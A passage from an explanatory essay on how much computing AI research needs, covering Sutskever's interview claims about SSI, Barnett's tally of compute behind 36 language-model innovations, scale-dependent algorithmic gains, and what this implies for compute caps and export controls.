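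Sutskever says only that one "could argue" that o1 was not the most compute-heavy thing in the world, and there is little public evidence to check this against. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and said that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning. As Sutskever describes the usual form of this method, a model takes thousands of steps towards a solution, receives a grade for the result, and learns from that grade about every step it took. OpenAI published charts in which o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer, but their computing axes had no numbers, and it did not disclose the total. Sutskever is well placed to know, since Nvidia (2026), in announcing an investment in SSI, credited him with leading the research behind such models. His remark presumably concerns only the reasoning training, which started from a language model that had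 already taken a great deal of computing to build.

Reinforcement learning has since come to require a lot of computing. Going by what people post on Twitter, Sutskever says companies now use more computing for it than for pre-training. That fits his distinction between proving an idea and building the best system with it.

### Choosing among fifty ideas

Patel objected that the Transformer did not become famous at once, and that researchers adopted it and built on it because it kept working as they used more and more computing. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, without the computing that other leading laboratories have, would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer and which would break down.

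Sutskever answered that SSI has more computing for research than people assume, and that someone doing something different does not need "the absolute maximal scale to prove it". He said SSI had enough to convince itself and anyone else that its work was correct. Patel had asked how SSI would choose an idea, but Sutskever's answer addressed whether it could test one. An idea can look good in a small test and fail in a large one, and a laboratory that cannot run the large test has to rely on judgement.

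In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues found that larger Transformers generally translated better, across models of 28 million to 213 million parameters. They also tested the design on working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. With little adjustment, its best score there beat all but two of the earlier results they listed. These findings gave researchers good reason to try a bigger model. But GPT-3 took over 13,000 times the compute of the big Transformer, and the translation results could not show that the design would keep improving that far. Patel's objection therefore does not refute the claim about proof, but it weakens the case for a small laboratory, which needs to know which of its proven ideas is worth a large investment.

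### The money for experiments

SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. Sutskever argued that its rivals' much larger sums are misleading, because much of that money pays for inference (running finished models for customers). Companies with products also need engineers and salespeople, and they devote part of their research effort to product features. He argued that the amount left for research is much closer to SSI's budget.

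Patel replied that, according to public estimates, companies like OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. That figure excludes inference and is more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that these rivals divide their computing among more lines of work and more kinds of data, such as images and sound.

If SSI spent all $3 billion on experiments over two years, it would have $1.5 billion a year. A rival with $5.5 billion would spend roughly the same on each line of work if it split its budget equally among three or four. So this answer is plausible as long as no rival concentrates on the problem SSI is trying to solve. But a rival that spreads its money also has more chances of a discovery, by Moravec's lottery-ticket argument.

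SSI's $3 billion was three million times the price of the two graphics cards Krizhevsky used for AlexNet. Sutskever argues that a laboratory can manage with less than the largest budget, but his own company doesn't show that a small budget is enough.

Sutskever has an interest in this conclusion because SSI needs investors and researchers to believe that a company with less computing can still win. He described SSI to Patel as "squarely an 'age of research' company". His examples therefore need checking, and the ones with published figures hold up reasonably well.

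### Sutskever's earlier statements

Sutskever used to emphasize different factors. In a remark that Branwen quotes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he said that the ideas behind deep learning already existed, but that the field had lacked large amounts of labelled data and computing, and the conviction that combining them with existing methods would work.

Patel had also interviewed him in 2023, while he was still at OpenAI, and published part of the conversation under the heading "New ideas are overrated". Sutskever's own view was milder. He said that coming up with new ideas is a modest part of the work, and that understanding results and existing ideas matters more. When Patel asked whether the ImageNet result had been a new idea or a new understanding, he called it "a new understanding of very old things". Neural networks and backpropagation, the training method built on the backward pass,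 already existed, but he said the most fundamental advance in deep learning was the discovery that a big network trained this way can do a great deal.

This makes AlexNet an awkward example for his 2025 argument. It proved that neural networks work when they are large and have enough data, and nobody could have proved that with a small network. ResNet's shortcuts are a much better example of a new method whose value is clear at modest scale.

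Sutskever had already made much of his 2025 argument to Patel in 2023. He said then that hardware was not stopping him from trying any idea. He thought academics could still find important insights, although companies would be the ones to turn them into capable systems. He also expected the supply of text to run out one day, and said the field would need other ways to improve models by then. He guessed that deep learning would have arrived perhaps a year later if he, Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born, because faster GPUs would have made these networks easy enough for others to try. That is close to Moravec's view that affordable computing leads to the discoveries.

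The biggest change was in his estimate of how far existing methods would go. In 2023 he expected them to go "really, really far", though he thought it quite likely that their exact form would not be the one that reached human-level AI. In 2025 he expected them to "go some distance and then peter out". In the earlier remark he was explaining a period when computing had been scarce, but by 2025 the large companies had plenty of it and, in his view, were all doing the same thing. The two accounts are compatible, since a field can first lack computing and later lack ideas. But he had also moved from a company with a great deal of computing to one with less, and outsiders cannot tell how much that affected his judgement.

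### SSI since the interview

On 27 July 2026 SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership that would increase SSI's computing tenfold. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI as expecting the increase within 12 months. SSI still had no product or revenue, but Nvidia invested after what it called "rare access" to SSI's secret research. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Daniel Levy, a co-founder, wrote that deep learning happens when a small, capable team "operates a big computer".

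Neither company disclosed the size of the investment. A Chinese report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), cites press accounts that put it at $5 billion. It also cites the data firm PitchBook, which counted $7 billion raised by SSI before the deal. If that count and Sutskever's figure of $3 billion are both right, SSI more than doubled its funding in the eight months after the interview. The report found 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer, so PitchBook's total comes to over $200 million per person.

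The sequence matches what Sutskever had described, with research on a smaller budget first and a much larger computer afterwards. It is weak evidence that the research works, because Nvidia also gains when an AI company builds on its chips. AlexNet won an open contest on a shared set of images, and Vaswani and colleagues published their results and code. SSI, by contrast, had published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). The investor Gavin Baker said in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month, and on 26 August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a launch might be close. SSI does not appear to have released a model by early December 2026, so outsiders still have nothing to test.

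## How much computing later innovations took, and what that means for limits on computing

Famous successes such as AlexNet, ResNet and the Transformer may have taken unusually little computing, so a fairer test is to list the methods used to build a modern AI system and add up the computing behind each. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for two language models: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether compute caps, which are proposed legal limits on the operations or hardware a developer may use, would slow the search for better methods.

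### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett collected 36 pre-training innovations from the technical reports on the two models and three of their predecessors. Some get more capability from the same compute, and others make hardware easier to use. For each innovation, he estimated the training compute of every model in the original paper, including comparison runs, and added up the estimates. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the hardware.

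The two measures can differ greatly. A method for spreading training over thousands of chips takes thousands of chips to test. But if it gives mathematically the same results as the method it replaces, a few passes are enough to check it, without training a whole model. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly for this reason.

| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
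|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into common fragments | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Processes all words together | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Divides a model's memory needs among chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | Marks the order of words | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
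| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance model size against data | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Compresses stored keys and values | 1.56 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 3.85 × 10²³ | Unknown |

All of the other 27 innovations took more computing than AlexNet's single training run. The one that took the least, a memory-saving way to compute attention, took four times as much as AlexNet.

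Among those 27, the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending per innovation nearly doubled each year.

Barnett also found that limiting researchers to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 GPUs. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and 15 of the 36 entries in his table are above that. A cap at GPT-3's level would have excluded just one.

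The hardware result is less certain, because only 23 entries have hardware figures. Nine of those exceed the limit of eight H100s. Of the 13 entries without figures, nine took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP each. Eight H100s running at 30% of peak speed would need between ten months and five years for each of these. If these nine also count as exceeding the limit, the total rises to 18 out of 32. However, most of the innovations known to exceed the limit are ways of training across many chips, which a developer with eight chips would not need.

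If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and, excluding cases with negligible computing, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress. The caps would still be strict, since he estimates they are one-tenth to one-hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Training Grok-3 took over 400 times as many FLOP as the cap would allow.

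### Which way the errors push

Papers rarely report failed experiments, so Barnett's totals are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The undercount could be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. But even if every total were ten times as high, Barnett's result would change only moderately, and a cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 15 of the 36 innovations instead of 21.

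More seriously, Barnett counts only the computing used for the paper that introduced a method. Other teams often used much more to confirm that the method worked in larger models. He also leaves out the earlier research that each method built on. Both omissions make caps on computing look less effective than they would be.

Closed laboratories are missing too. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind work at the largest scales, and their unpublished methods may have needed more computing than the published ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and data of this kind could fill the gap.

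Most of these researchers had plenty of computing. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small systems, so we can't infer how much computing they needed from how much they used. The growth trend has the same weakness, since people with bigger clusters tend to run bigger experiments even when the idea doesn't require them.

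Barnett's count takes its innovations from working systems, which removes some of the bias in famous examples, but it still includes only successes. The Transformer took the fourth-smallest amount of computing among the 27 innovations with measurable totals, and the median innovation took about 70 times as much. Much of that difference arises because most of the others came later. The count also gives every innovation the same weight, whether it made training 50 times more efficient or only slightly better.

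### Whether small trials reveal what works at scale

A cap on computing does less harm to research if ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help large models a lot but help small models little or even harm them. They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. From published results, they estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, which they class as compute-dependent, and about 1.7 for rotary position embedding, which they class as compute-independent.

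The experiments tested the distinction on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. The gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps the altered model took to match the baseline's final error. If the altered model never matched it, the target was the altered model's own best error.

| Change to the baseline | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
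|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues had classed the last two as compute-dependent, and both did better in the larger model, as expected. But the gains expected to be independent of scale shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The published figures also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a clearly lower error than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), so its gain should be more than 1 by the definition above. These results are weak evidence for the classification, because they cover only two model sizes and the runs were about a twelfth as long as full training.

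Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, make a stronger case that scale matters. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time. Most of them had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total improvement of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before the Transformer, but the measured improvement was only 7.9 times.

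They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. In both, error falls as a power of compute, but it falls faster for Transformers. If the avoidable part of the error is proportional to C^(−a) for LSTMs and C^(−b) for Transformers, where C is compute, the Transformer's gain grows as:

C^(1 − a/b)

When a and b are equal, the gain is constant, and when b is larger, it rises without limit. The measured gain was 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, implies a gain of 352 from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers. A better balance between model size and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by another 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20. The large figures depend on extending the curves about a millionfold beyond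 that level, and the LSTMs might have done better with more tuning.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing would make it harder to discover new methods as well as to benefit from them. Their two main examples support this unevenly. The Transformer's advantage was far greater at large scale, but it was already visible in tiny models. A small laboratory could therefore have discovered the design, but as Patel objected to Sutskever, it could not have known how well the design would work at larger scales.

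The second example is a better case of small experiments misleading people. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan estimated how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Partly because its experiments were small, the team recommended too little data. The Chinchilla paper corrected this in 2022, with experiments that took about 10²³ FLOP. The two recipes perform about equally well within the range Kaplan's team tested, and the difference appears only in larger models.

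### Replacing computing with better judgement

Researchers with less computing might compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully, or by hiring more people to think about them. How well this works depends on whether labour and computing are substitutes or complements. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using changes in relative prices, and got inconclusive results. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

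Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, cutting research compute to a tenth slows progress to about 35% of its former speed, and a laboratory would need 6.6 times as much labour to make up the loss. Both the exponents and the form of the equation are assumptions. If every idea needs its own large experiment, extra labour would help much less.

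Tadepalli applies the formula to an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in the company's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have expanded its research compute to keep up with its faster researchers, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. Outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is right because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

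AI systems are already better than human experts at getting results from a small amount of computing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or pre-training a language model. The expert or model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer wrote and ran the code for every attempt. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. AI models' efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

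At 30% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 40 hours, which matches Barnett's count for all the experiments in the Transformer paper. That budget is therefore enough for a good deal of useful research. But Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether the winning methods would work in larger models. They labelled 540 of the AI models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The best AI models mostly combined known methods. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, which is closer to real research, the two AI models they tried lost half or more of their efficiency.

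Running the AI models that do the research also takes computing, which the 40 hours do not include. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. A cap on hardware would limit these models as well as their experiments.

### Smaller training runs, larger research budgets

According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a quarter of the estimate for Grok-3, a model from early 2025. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point about algorithms on X, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

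Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because the final training run is now a small part of what a leading company spends on computing. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $230 million at 30% of peak speed and $2.50 per H100-hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use. According to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes running models for customers.

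Some of the algorithmic progress may come from increases in scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a series of ever-larger Transformers of the same design appears to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distorts companies' own figures very little, because they probably measure progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

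### Caps and export controls

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He draws the same conclusion about US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. He reasons that rival states probably already have enough hardware for the experiments.

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example. Sanderson and colleagues note that its training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with the export rules. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed no better. The comparison is rough because some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which also leave out the research behind the design.

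Barnett's table gives an idea of that research. It lists five of DeepSeek's own innovations, and the published experiments for them used 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, nearly a fifth of the final run by the same 30% rule. A thousand H800s could run those experiments in about three weeks, so export controls that leave a company with thousands of chips would not prevent them. A cap at GPT-2's level would have excluded all five innovations. Even so, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the chip bans are a bigger problem for the company than money.

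The effect of a cap also depends on how regulators define it. Barnett describes one version that would give each developer 10²¹ FLOP a month. A laboratory could then repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper 25 times a month, but would need 13 years to repeat the experiments behind DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. Under this cap, a laboratory could find many ideas that take little computing to test, but very few that need large experiments to confirm.

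People who expect the largest gains to need such confirmation see more value in limits on computing. Sanderson and colleagues think hardware controls would slow the most important advances without stopping the rest. Gundlach and colleagues write that energy shortages, chip supply or regulation "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress. Tadepalli's analysis supports rules aimed at research compute, which a threshold on the size of single training runs would mostly miss.

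Limits on computing also become harder to enforce as training needs less of it. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's 10²⁶ figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough for dangerous systems. Another user replied that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the largest may have used more. A run of that size would still occupy about 10,000 H100s for a year, which is hard to hide. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and publishing those algorithms lets everyone benefit.

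Barnett shares this worry, and does not conclude from his results that governments should give up on managing algorithmic progress. He thinks caps must be combined with other measures, such as legal frameworks, and that some delay in the benefits of AI is probably worth the added safety. Sanderson and colleagues also want oversight to cover both algorithmic research and hardware, but they warn that monitoring research faces political resistance and that governments may lack the capacity for it.
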